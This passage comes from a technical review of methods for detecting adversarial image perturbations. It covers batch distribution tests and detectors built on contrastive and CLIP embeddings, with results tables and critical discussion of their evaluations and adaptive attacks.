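| 2/255 | 0.554 | 0.752 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3/255 | 0.871 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4/255 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

USAD's power was about 1 against all five attacks tested, for every budget from 4/255 to 8/255. Under the ℓ2 norm, with budgets from 48/255 to 104/255, USAD was nearly perfect from 64/255 upwards. A distance of 64/255 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about 1.2/255. Under both norms, detection therefore becomes reliable when values change by between one and two pixel levels. However, all the iterative attacks ran for only five steps, which is few by current standards.

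Smaller batches barely affected USAD when every image was attacked. With PGD at 4/255, its power was still 1.000 with 10 images, compared with 0.752 for the best MMD test and 0.292 for SAMMD. Mixing in clean images reduced USAD's power far more. The next table shows the share of batches flagged when only some of the 50 images were attacked, again with PGD at 4/255.

| Share attacked | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
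|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.828 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.344 | 0.356 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.196 | 0.142 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 0% | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

If a share π of the queries is attacked, the true MMD² is π² times its value for a fully attacked batch, so it falls to 4% of that value when 20% of the queries are attacked. PCD has the same form and loses power in much the same way. VD retains the most power, but at 20%, combining it with PCD gives less than half the power of VD alone.

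USAD, the combination, withstands an adaptive attack better than VD or PCD alone. Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker access to the classifier and the detector, and used a version of PGD that raises the classification loss while lowering the detector's statistic. With a budget of 4/255 and batches of 10 images, VD's power fell from 1.000 to 0.186 and PCD's from 0.486 to 0.388, while USAD's fell only to 0.818. USAD's power under attack was 0.998 with batches of 20 and 1.000 with batches of 30.

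This is encouraging but not a strong test. The attack subtracts the detector's statistic from the summed losses without weighting them, although the two are on unrelated scales. A similar imbalance weakened Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout, but not their second. An attacker could also weaken the signal by sending more clean images, without changing the attack.

### What an alarm about a batch means

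The operator cannot tell from a flagged batch which images are attacked, or how many. Zhou and colleagues suggest slowing down the source of the queries, having a person review them, or running a slower detector on each image. VD and PCD are sums over the queries, so the operator can also rank images by how much each adds to the total. But the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch, and a high rank does not establish that an image is attacked.

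The test checks for a change in distribution, so a run of night photographs or a new camera might trigger an alarm without an attack. Zhou and colleagues report that VD and PCD separated batches with one harmless change from attacked batches. That helps someone who has examples of both, but the permutation test compares the queries only with the clean reference set.

Rare attacks are a problem for batch tests too. If the earlier service divides its 1,000,000 images, 1,000 of them attacked, into batches of 50, it has 20,000 batches to test. An attacker who sends all the attacked images together fills 20 batches. Even if the test flags all 20, at α = 0.05 it may also flag about 999 of the 19,980 clean batches, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Lowering α to 0.001 would cut the false alarms to about 20, but it requires at least 999 shuffles and reduces the test's power. If the attacked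 images are instead spread out with one per batch, each makes up only 2% of its batch. USAD caught only 35% of batches when 20% of the images were attacked.

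## Detection with embeddings from contrastive pre-training

An operator can check images one at a time by comparing them using a network other than the classifier. Several detectors do this with a frozen encoder pre-trained with a contrastive loss, while others retrain the encoder for the task.

### How contrastive pre-training works

SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an image encoder without class labels. It makes two altered copies, called views, of each image in a batch. It crops each copy at random and may also flip it, shift its colours, blur it or turn it grey. The encoder and a small extra network turn each view into an embedding. Training adjusts the weights so that the two views of one image get similar embeddings and views of different images get dissimilar ones. After training, users normally keep the encoder and discard the extra network.

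For one view, the loss is

L = −log[exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ))]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity to the other view of the same image, and the sₖ are the similarities to views of other images, called negatives. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

With τ = 0.1, two negatives with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 have exponentials of e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7. If the matching view has a similarity of 0.9, its exponential is e⁹ ≈ 8,103, which is 99.7% of the total, and the loss is about 0.003. If its similarity is only 0.4, its exponential is e⁴ ≈ 54.6, its share falls to 71%, and the loss rises to about 0.35. Training therefore still pushes the two views closer together, even though the match is already more similar than either negative.

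With τ = 1, the same two cases give losses of 0.69 and 0.97, so even a nearly perfect match leaves a large loss. A low temperature also concentrates the loss on the most similar negatives. The negative with similarity 0.3 counts 7.4 times as much as the one with similarity 0.1 at τ = 0.1, but only 1.2 times as much at τ = 1.

Real batches contain many more negatives. In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet with a temperature of 0.1 and batches of 1,024 images, so each view had one match and 2,046 negatives. An encoder that gave all 2,047 the same similarity would have a loss of log 2,047, or about 7.6.

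CLIP replaces the second view with a caption. A text encoder embeds the captions, and the loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. After this training, CLIP can classify images without further training by embedding a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and choosing the class whose phrase is most similar to the image.

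### Why an attack on a classifier might show up in the encoder

An attack on an ordinary classifier follows the gradient of a loss computed from class labels. SimCLR trains its encoder without those labels, and nothing in the attack preserves the relations the encoder learned. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that contrastive encoders are therefore well suited to detecting such attacks. They expect the perturbation to make it harder for the encoder to match altered copies of the same image, which it does very well on clean images.

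The loss also trains the encoder to keep detail that a classifier could discard. A classifier only has to separate dogs from cats, but a contrastive encoder has to distinguish each dog image in the batch from the other dog images. Some of that extra detail may reveal a perturbation.

However, attacks often transfer between networks, so an attack on the classifier can move the encoder's embedding towards the wrong class too. The argument also fails when the attacker targets the encoder directly, which is the normal situation if CLIP is itself the classifier.

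### A linear boundary between clean and attacked embeddings

*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) uses a ResNet-50 that others had pre-trained on ImageNet with SimCLR. The network turns an image x into a vector φ(x) of 2,048 numbers. The paper's detector, SimCat, computes w·φ(x) + b and flags the image as attacked if the result is positive. Only the weights w and the constant b are trained, by logistic regression on clean and attacked images.

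The table shows how accuracy grew with the number of attacked training images, each paired with a clean counterpart. Random guessing would be right half the time. The ImageNet detector was trained and tested on eight attacks at once, including PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, small warps and recolouring, and its number of training images in the table is per attack.

| Attacked training images | SVHN, PGD (ℓ∞, 8/255) | SVHN, PGD (ℓ2, 1.0) | ImageNet, eight attacks |
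|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.5% | 71.9% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 88.5% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| 25 | 92.4% | 81.7% | 74.3% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 85.7% | 76.5% |

Embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained with class labels gave lower accuracy in every case, by 8 to 14 percentage points on SVHN and by 5 to 7 on ImageNet. This supports the idea that contrastive training retains useful information. But an ImageNet accuracy of 76.5% is far too low for a service where attacks are rare.

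SimCat detected most unseen attacks nearly as well as familiar ones. After training on 20 examples of each of seven attacks, its accuracy on the eighth was 66% to 80%, except for the Carlini-Wagner attack, where it was 51%, close to guessing.

Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because distances between its embeddings roughly follow human perception. In an earlier study, people had looked at clean and attacked images side by side for two seconds and said whether they were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated with the average distance between the images' SimCLR embeddings (correlation 0.85). The distances for recolouring attacks were too small, probably because SimCLR is trained to ignore colour shifts.

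They also attacked the encoder and the classifier together. They took images that were already adversarial and added a further ℓ2 change of up to 2.0 to cause both a wrong label and a "clean" verdict. SimCat flagged only 39% of these images. Retraining the linear model on such attacks raised this to 72% and left its ordinary accuracy about the same, at 74%.

### Comparing altered copies of one image

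CADet, the detector of Guille-Escuret and colleagues, needs no attacked images at all. It tests directly whether the encoder can still match altered copies of the image:

1. Make 50 copies of the image with random crops and flips, and embed each one.
2. Average the cosine similarity over pairs of copies. Call the result m_in.
3. Average the similarity between these copies and 50 copies of each of 300 clean reference images. Call the result m_out.
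4. Compute the score m_in + γ·m_out, where low values are suspicious. The constant γ gives both terms the same variance on a second set of 2,000 clean images.
5. Find the share of those 2,000 images that score lower, and flag the image if the share is below the false positive rate that the operator accepts.

On clean ImageNet images, m_in averaged 0.972 with a standard deviation of about 0.009. It fell to 0.954 under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack and to 0.948 under FGSM, drops of two to three standard deviations. m_out changed by less than half a standard deviation, so nearly all the evidence of an attack comes from the copies of the image. m_out is more useful for recognising objects absent from the training data.

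*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents BEYOND, a detector that also makes 50 altered copies of the image but takes the classifier's answer into account. It uses an encoder with an added output layer that predicts class labels. BEYOND counts the copies that get the same label from this layer as the original image gets from the classifier. It also counts the copies whose embeddings are close enough to that of the original, and flags the image if either count is too low. It sets its thresholds using only clean images.

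BEYOND's main encoder, SimSiam, is closely related to SimCLR but pulls two views of an image together without using negatives. BEYOND does not depend on this difference. With MoCo v3, which uses a contrastive loss, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.98 for all seven attacks tested, slightly higher than with SimSiam.

The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet for unaware attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of about 13/255 for FGSM and 5/255 for PGD. The two detectors protected different classifiers, so small differences in their AUROC mean little.

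| Attack | CADet, encoder trained with labels | CADet, contrastive encoder | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| PGD | 0.753 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.710 | 0.959 | 0.955 |

The choice of encoder makes a large difference to CADet, although some of the gap may come from how Guille-Escuret and colleagues prepared the attacks. They used a ResNet-50 trained with labels, which resembles the weaker encoder more than the contrastive one.

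They also tested the contrastive encoder on batches of images, using the MMD statistic. Against PGD, its AUROC was 0.84 with five images and 0.97 with ten, compared with 0.61 and 0.71 for the encoder trained with labels. Comparing 50 copies of one image therefore gave about as much evidence as comparing up to ten different images.

BEYOND's true positive rates at a fixed false positive rate are less impressive than its AUROC. In an earlier preprint, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) set the false positive rate to 5% and the perturbation budget to 8/255. On ImageNet, BEYOND detected 90% of PGD images and 84% of AutoAttack images, but only 77% of Carlini-Wagner images and 61% of FGSM images. On CIFAR-10, the rates were between 83% and 93%.

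The added output layer's lower accuracy on ImageNet is probably part of the reason. It labels 68.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the classifier, so the two disagree on at least 12.6% of clean images. BEYOND must therefore allow a lot of disagreement to keep its false positive rate at 5%. On CIFAR-10, the two accuracies differ by less than one point.

He and colleagues explain the similarity check with a linear approximation. Suppose an attack shifts an image's embedding by ε and the embedding of its cropped or recoloured copy by m. Because the encoder gives a clean image and its copy nearly the same embedding, the attacked image and its copy must be at least ‖ε‖ − ‖m‖ apart. If the shifts have lengths of 4 and 2, the distance is at least 2. For the result to hold, cropping or recolouring must weaken the attack, and the attack must shift this encoder's embeddings much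 further than random noise would. He and colleagues cite earlier work for the weakening but assume that noise has little effect.

Like Moayeri and Feizi, He et al. attacked the encoder and the classifier together. They argue that BEYOND's two checks are hard to evade together because an attacker needs a large perturbation to make the copies take the wrong label, but a small one to keep their embeddings close to the original's. Robust accuracy with detection was 88.4% at a perturbation budget of about 2.6/255, but fell to 13.8% at 8/255. CADet's main tests use attacks on the classifier alone.

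### Comparing an image with descriptions of damage

CLIP allows a detector to compare an image with text instead of with other images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* introduces a detector called A4D that uses ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with adversarial perturbations". It works as follows:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between each phrase and each of 200 clean images.
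2. Rescale the similarities for each phrase so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the first principal component, v, which is the weighting of the ten phrases along which the clean images vary most.
4. For a new image, rescale its ten similarities in the same way to get u, and compute the score u·v. High values are suspicious.

If v weighted all the phrases equally, the score would be proportional to the average of the rescaled similarities. An image would then score highly if it matched descriptions of damage better than clean images usually do.

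The table gives the AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, for attacks on two of the four classifiers tested. For comparison, the "noise estimate" columns give the results of a simple baseline that uses wavelets to measure how much fine-grained noise an image contains. FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, BIM and Square Attack had a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | A4D, Wide ResNet | Noise estimate, Wide ResNet | A4D, ConvNeXt | Noise estimate, ConvNeXt |
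|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| PGD | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.873 |
| AutoAttack | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 0.877 |
| BIM | 0.994 | 0.829 | 0.832 | 0.699 |
| Square Attack | 0.936 | 0.703 | 0.982 | 0.704 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.780 | 0.505 | 0.628 | 0.504 |
| DeepFool | 0.776 | 0.501 | 0.635 | 0.502 |

Adding CLIP embeddings to the noise estimate doesn't improve detection of FGSM, but it does help against the other attacks, especially Square Attack. The paper attributes the weak results for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to perturbations that follow the edges in the image, whereas the other attacks' perturbations look more like noise. But Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool also search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, instead of using a budget of 8/255, and the smaller size of their perturbations might explain the results just as well.

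A4D is "zero-shot" in the sense that it never trains on attacked images, but attacked images did influence its design. The researchers chose the phrases by hand according to how well they worked on a validation set. The phrase "a noisy image" did not separate clean from attacked images at all. They also chose the principal component over a maximum, minimum or mean because it did best on a validation set that included several kinds of attack. For one classifier, DeiT-Small, the results in the main comparison are identical to the validation results, so they apparently do not come from new images.

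All the attacks targeted only the classifiers, not CLIP. A4D can therefore protect a classifier that its operator cannot inspect, but the results do not show whether it would detect attacks that also used CLIP's public weights.

### Profiles of responses to ordinary phrases

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* also compares images with text, but its 70 phrases describe ordinary things in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. CLIP both classifies the images and provides the detector's information, so every attack in the paper targets the encoder.

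The detector condenses the 70 similarities, and how they change when the image changes slightly, into 43 numbers. Most describe the categories, for example with the average and highest similarity in each. Others measure how far the similarities for the two leading categories are from those of clean images. Another group comes from a graph that links phrases with similar text embeddings. If s_i is the image's similarity to phrase i and A_ij is the strength of the link between phrases i and j, the graph's energy is the sum of A_ij·(s_i − s_j)² over all links, which is high when closely related phrases get very different similarities.

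The detector also shifts the image slightly, blurs it and adjusts its contrast, then measures how much the embedding and the similarities change. A small neural network, trained on both clean and attacked images, combines the 43 numbers into a score. The threshold for this score is set using validation data.

The following results are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, a common version of CLIP. PGD, its momentum version and AutoAttack have a budget of about 10/255. The flow attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The last column uses only the probability of CLIP's top class.

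| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD only | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | – | 0.900 |
| PGD with momentum | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.704 |
| Flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.940 |
| AutoAttack | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.944 |

The detector did much better than the top probability on this dataset and on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. But on Tiny-ImageNet, with the same version of CLIP, the top probability alone had an AUROC above 0.99 for all five attacks and did better than the trained detector on four of them. With two other versions of CLIP, the results on Tiny-ImageNet were mixed.

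Removing parts of the detector showed that the slightly altered copies matter most. With only the category features, the detector caught 74.1% of PGD images at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the two stability measures raised this to 88.3%, and the complete set reached 92.9%. Detection is also slower, because the encoder has to process four images instead of one. The total time per image rises from about 6 milliseconds for the top probability to 29.

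When the attacks also took the detector into account, the AUROC fell to 0.77–0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81–0.86 on STL-10. Four simpler scores based on distances between embeddings did worse in the same test, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.78.

### Distance from clean embeddings

Those simpler scores are the basis of GAD-VLP, a 2025 detector for vision-language models, and its successor, GeoDetect. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, compare an image's embedding with a set of clean embeddings in four ways:

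- The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the ten closest embeddings in a random batch of clean ones.
- The Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)), measures how far the embedding z is from the clean average μ. It uses the covariance matrix Σ to count a shift as larger in directions where clean embeddings vary little.
- Kernel density, as in the detector of Feinman and colleagues, measures how crowded the region around z is. Here low values are suspicious.
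- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

The LID estimate is −1 divided by the average of log(r_j/r_max), where r₁, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest clean embeddings and r_max is the largest of them. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 19. A high value means the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, as they would be for a point outside the region where clean embeddings lie.

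Hasanebrahimi and colleagues expect attacks to cause this because the embeddings of vision-language models vary mostly in a few directions. In one version of CLIP, attacked images had more of their embedding in directions that clean images rarely use. The paper also includes a theorem that an embedding far enough from the clean manifold has a larger expected distance to a random clean embedding than a clean one does. The stated conditions don't guarantee this result. If the manifold were a long line, a point slightly above its middle would be closer to most of the line than a point at one end would be. The theorem needs a further assumption, such as that the clean embeddings all lie close together.

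The detectors are calibrated on 80% of a mixture of clean and attacked images and tested on the rest. For three of the scores, the attacked images only help set the threshold, which does not affect the AUROC. LID depends more on the attacked images because it fits a logistic regression to combine values from several encoder layers.

The next table gives the AUROC on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ALBEF model passes its image and text embeddings to another network, which fuses them. The attacks targeted either the image embedding or the fused one.

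| Score | CLIP, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, fused embedding attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.519 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| Kernel density | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.668 |
| LID | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.788 |

The scores work best when the attack acts directly on the embedding that they measure. Such an attack is designed to move the image's embedding away from its original position, so the result is usually far from clean embeddings. An attack on the fused embedding need not move the image embedding as far, and the nearest-neighbour score then does little better than guessing. On TCL, a similar model, the score did worse than guessing in tests of matching images with captions, with an AUROC of about 0.33. Most attacked images in those tests were closer to the clean embeddings than clean images were, which is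 the opposite of what the theory predicts.

These attacks all target the encoder, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to lower the detector's score. For CLIP's ViT-B/16 version on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, this attack reduced the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score from 1.00 to 0.61 and that of LID from 0.99 to 0.32. LID's AUROC fell less on the COCO dataset, from 1.00 to 0.84. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust under this attack, but these results support that only for some combinations of score, model and dataset.

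### Noise, compression and unfamiliar photographs

A frozen encoder may also respond to harmless changes. The main test results for these six detectors do not include how often they falsely flag clean images with added noise or ordinary JPEG compression. This is a serious gap because the photographs people upload are often grainy or heavily compressed. One of Moayeri and Feizi's attacks has "JPEG" in its name, but it deliberately alters the values that JPEG compression stores, so it does not test ordinary compression.

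A4D seems the most likely to raise false alarms on noisy images. Two of its ten phrases explicitly mention noise, and it performs best against attacks whose perturbations resemble noise. The paper also cites earlier findings that the length of CLIP's embeddings grows as an image gets noisier.

The risk is harder to judge for CADet and BEYOND. Their encoders were trained to ignore changes such as crops and colour shifts, but not added noise or compression. If noise affects all the altered copies of an image in the same way, the copies' embeddings might stay similar and cause no alarm. However, BEYOND assumes this stability in its mathematical argument rather than testing it.

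Contrastive embeddings appear to be sensitive to harmless differences too. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs collected to match the CIFAR-10 test set as closely as possible. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the contrastive encoder in a batch test and distinguished the two sets in every trial with 1,000 images from each, and in 70% of trials with 200. With an encoder trained on labels, they distinguished the sets in only 31% of trials with 200. The sensitivity that helps to detect attacks can therefore also cause false alarms when the type of photograph changes.

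A frozen encoder does not necessarily make a detector sensitive to noise, though. The low-pass filter check of Nie and colleagues also uses a frozen CLIP encoder, but it hardly reacted to Gaussian noise in their tests. It would be easy to test the other detectors in a similar way. Until someone does, a service that receives ordinary uploads should treat a false positive rate of 5% measured on tidy test images as a minimum.

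## Tuning an encoder to set attacked images apart

A frozen encoder can be used to detect an attack only if its pre-training happened to make it sensitive to perturbations. A designer can instead train an encoder, or a few parameters added to one, to place clean and attacked images in different regions of the embedding space. A detector then checks which region an image's embedding falls in.

### Choosing which images match

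A contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of matching images together and pushes others apart, and the designer decides which images match. Suppose a training batch contains a clean cat, an attacked version of that cat, and the same two versions of a dog. Matching the attacked cat with the attacked dog trains the encoder to pick up features that perturbed images share, while matching it with the clean cat trains the encoder to ignore the perturbation.

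| Matching images | Non-matching images | What the encoder learns |
|---|---|---|
| Clean with clean, attacked with attacked | Clean with attacked | To separate attacked images from clean ones |
| Attacked images made by the same method | Attacked images made by different methods | To tell attacks apart |
| Two altered copies of one clean image | Copies of different clean images | What clean images look like |
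| A clean image and its attacked version | Different images | To ignore attacks |

The triplet loss, which Florian Schroff and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2015, shows the effect of this choice with only three images. One is the anchor, one is a matching image (the positive) and one is a non-matching image (the negative). If their embeddings are f_a, f_p and f_n, the loss is

L = max(0, ‖f_a − f_p‖² − ‖f_a − f_n‖² + m)

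The loss is 0 once the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by at least the margin m.

Let the margin m be 0.5, and let the embeddings be (0, 0) for the attacked cat, (0, 2) for the attacked dog and (1, 0) for the clean cat. The attacked cat is the anchor, and its squared distance is 4 to the attacked dog and 1 to the clean cat. If the attacked dog is the positive, the loss is 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so training moves the attacked dog closer to the anchor and the clean cat farther away. If the clean cat is the positive, 1 − 4 + 0.5 is negative, so the loss is 0 and training does not change the encoder, which already places the three images as the designer wants.

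Many triplets soon reach a loss of 0 and then no longer help train the encoder. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore uses the closest negative in each batch.

### Four detectors and their losses

Only two of the following four detectors use a contrastive loss. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) gives attacked images their own cluster by measuring distances to fixed centres. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li, Angelov and Suri, 2024) uses contrastive losses but trains only on clean images. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tunes CLIP, a contrastively trained model, with an ordinary classification loss. *ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues,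 2025) adds the triplet loss to a classification loss.

| Detector | Parameters trained | Training images | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (2020) | The whole network | MNIST or CIFAR-10, clean and attacked with PGD | Distance to an assigned centre | Distance to the nearest class centre |
| Clean images only (2024) | The whole encoder, 27 to 46 million | 50,000 clean ImageNet images | Three contrastive losses | No formula given |
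| CLIP with additions (2025) | An adapter and prompt vectors, 0.59 million | 1,999 clean and 8,000 attacked faces | Cross-entropy | Probability of "Adversarial" |
| ForensicsSAM's detector (2025) | A ResNet-18 with added output layers | About 15,000 photographs, clean and attacked | Cross-entropy plus triplet loss | An output between 0 and 1 |

### A cluster for attacked images

Joe and colleagues first attacked a digit classifier to make it output wrong labels they had chosen. The embeddings of the attacked images formed their own clusters, but these overlapped with the clusters of clean images with those labels. A detector that measures distance to clean images cannot separate overlapping clusters, so the researchers trained a network to move them apart.

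Each class has a fixed centre, and attacked images have theirs at the origin. With two classes and two-number embeddings, the centres could be (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0). Training repeats these steps:

1. Attack each training image with PGD, moving its embedding towards the nearest centre of a wrong class.
2. If the embedding gets within that class's detection threshold, label the image "attacked". Otherwise, give it its original label.
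3. Update all the weights to move every embedding, clean or attacked, closer to the centre for its label.

The second step combines two of the pairings in the first table. It uses successful attacks to train the network to separate attacked images, and failed attacks to train it to ignore perturbations.

In use, the network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre and flags it if the distance is above a threshold. An image at (6, 1) is about 4.1 from the centre at (10, 0), so a threshold of 3 would flag it. Each class has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of that class's clean images.

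An adaptive attack on this detector is simple because moving an embedding towards a wrong centre both changes the label and lowers the score. Joe and colleagues ran such an attack for 1,000 steps with several step sizes and kept the result that was best for the attacker. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the attack caused to be mislabelled without being flagged, counting only images the system handled correctly when clean. In the third column, attacked images always kept their original class during training. The last two columns show adversarially trained classifiers that flag images whose highest class probability is low. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.

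| Perturbation budget | Separate cluster | Attacked images keep their class | Mądry and colleagues' training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (about 8/255) | 40% | 55% | 44% | 40% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 (about 15/255) | 61% | 89% | 80% | 82% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| ℓ1, 50 | 72% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| ℓ0, 20 | 53% | 60% | 53% | 64% |

Only the budget in the first row matches the training attacks, and there the separate cluster had almost no advantage over adversarial training. Combining the attack's success rate with clean accuracy gives a robust accuracy with detection of about 50% for the separate cluster, 49% for Mądry and colleagues' method and 50% for TRADES. At the larger ℓ∞ budget, the same calculation gives 33%, 17% and 15%. The separate cluster therefore helped mainly against perturbations not used in training. Detectors based on LID and the Mahalanobis distance did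 far worse, failing on 100% of images (to the nearest percent) at both ℓ∞ budgets.

The separate cluster was worse at ranking attacked images apart from clean ones, with an average AUROC of 0.69 at the training budget, compared with 0.89 for Mądry and colleagues' method. On MNIST, the reported worst case also understates how often attacks can succeed. PGD succeeded on at most 51% of images across all budgets, but the Carlini-Wagner attack with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 succeeded on 57%, even though the threshold in that test flagged twice as many clean digits. The same attack succeeded on only 7% of images against TRADES.

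### Learning only from clean images

Li, Angelov and Suri never show their encoder an attacked image. They train a modified ResNet-50 from scratch, without labels, by adding up three contrastive losses:

- The first matches two altered copies of an image. For each image, the program chooses the pair of alterations that makes the loss largest, so the match is hard to learn.
- The second groups images around prototypes, which are the most typical images of each cluster, and adjusts the loss so that the clusters are about equally compact.
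- The third separates individual images that share a prototype, by comparing each with up to ten stored examples.

The hope is that a perturbation moves an image away from the prototypes of its true class without making it resemble those of another class. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) offers some independent support for learning from clean images. It trained a small contrastive network on a classifier's features, using only clean images. Attacks on the classifier also raised the contrastive loss, which they did not target.

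Li and colleagues tested seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and JSMA, on images from three datasets that they had not used in training. With all seven attacks averaged, the largest encoder gave these results:

| Dataset | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 86.8% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 5.2% |
| COCO | 85.6% | 8.3% |

On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, SimCat flagged 72.9% of attacked images and 14.9% of clean ones. All three losses helped. With only the first, the new encoder flagged 68.9% of attacked images and 23.3% of clean ones. Adding the second changed these rates to 82.8% and 9.6%.

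If one image in a thousand were attacked, the ImageNet-R rates would give about 71 false alarms for every correct one. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector, and the PGD settings were poor. The step size was twice the perturbation budget, so every step pushed each pixel value to one limit or the other. Averaging the results over the seven attacks hides whether the encoder missed one of them much more often than the rest.

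### Small additions to CLIP

Zhang and colleagues leave CLIP's own weights frozen and train two additions. The first is an adapter, a two-layer network A that adjusts the image embedding f:

f* = r·A(f) + (1 − r)·f

The constant r sets how much of the new embedding comes from the adapter. If r is 0.2, for example, 80% of the original embedding remains.

The second addition is a learned prompt, a short sequence of trainable vectors that replaces a written phrase such as "a photo of a". The text encoder receives these vectors followed by "Clean" or "Adversarial". The detector compares the image embedding with the two resulting text embeddings and converts the similarities into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The complete detector takes a weighted average of the confidence of the adapter and that of the learned prompt.

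In practice, the detector is a classifier for known attacks that benefits from CLIP's pre-training, although its stated aim is to model natural images closely enough that any attack stands out. Its training set contains four attacked images for every clean one, with 1,000 from each of eight attacks, and the loss trains it to tell the two groups apart. After training on all eight attacks, the detector had an accuracy of between 99.80% and 99.87% on each. A ResNet-18 trained for the same task, with 19 times as many trainable parameters, reached 97.92% on FGSM.

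The choice of images may have made the task easier. Zhang and colleagues say they took the clean training faces from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and ran the attacks on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality reprocessed version. If so, the detector could score well partly by recognising the reprocessing.

### A triplet-trained detector

ForensicsSAM finds edited regions in photographs. It adapts SAM, a large public model that outlines objects. An attacker can spoil the results by perturbing an image to disturb SAM's encoder, so Peng, Tan and colleagues built a separate detector for such perturbations. For this detector, an edited photograph counts as clean unless someone has also perturbed it to mislead the model.

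The detector is a ResNet-18 with a projection layer that produces the embedding for the triplet loss and an output layer that produces the score. In each triplet, the positive is another image of the same type as the anchor, clean or attacked, and the negative is of the opposite type. The total loss is the cross-entropy of the score plus half the triplet loss. All the attacked training images come from MI-FGSM (BIM with momentum), at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The detector flags an image if its score exceeds 0.5.

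Across ten test sets, the detector correctly identified 99.8% of clean images on average, and it flagged at least 99.8% of attacked images for each of four attacks at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 12/255. Three of the attacks and the larger budget were new to the detector. However, all four attacks used the same step size and targeted the same public encoder, so they may leave similar traces.

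Peng, Tan and colleagues also tried to mislead the detector. They made perturbations against the public network they had built it from and added these to clean and attacked images. The trained detector still flagged 99.9% of both groups. However, this was a transfer attack, and they did not test an attacker who has the trained detector and could follow the gradient of its score directly.

The paper also does not test the detector without the triplet loss, so the near-perfect results do not show that contrastive training helped. A picture of the embeddings shows two clearly separate clusters after training, but cross-entropy alone might have separated them too. The paper tests how well the complete system finds edited regions in noisy or compressed images, but it does not give the detector's false positive rate on those images.

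### Attacks that were not in the training set

A detector trained on attacked images may learn features common to all perturbations, or only those specific to one attack algorithm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training their detector on one attack at a time. The table shows the detector's accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient to make the perturbation transfer better, and TIPIM is designed to hide a person's identity from face recognition.

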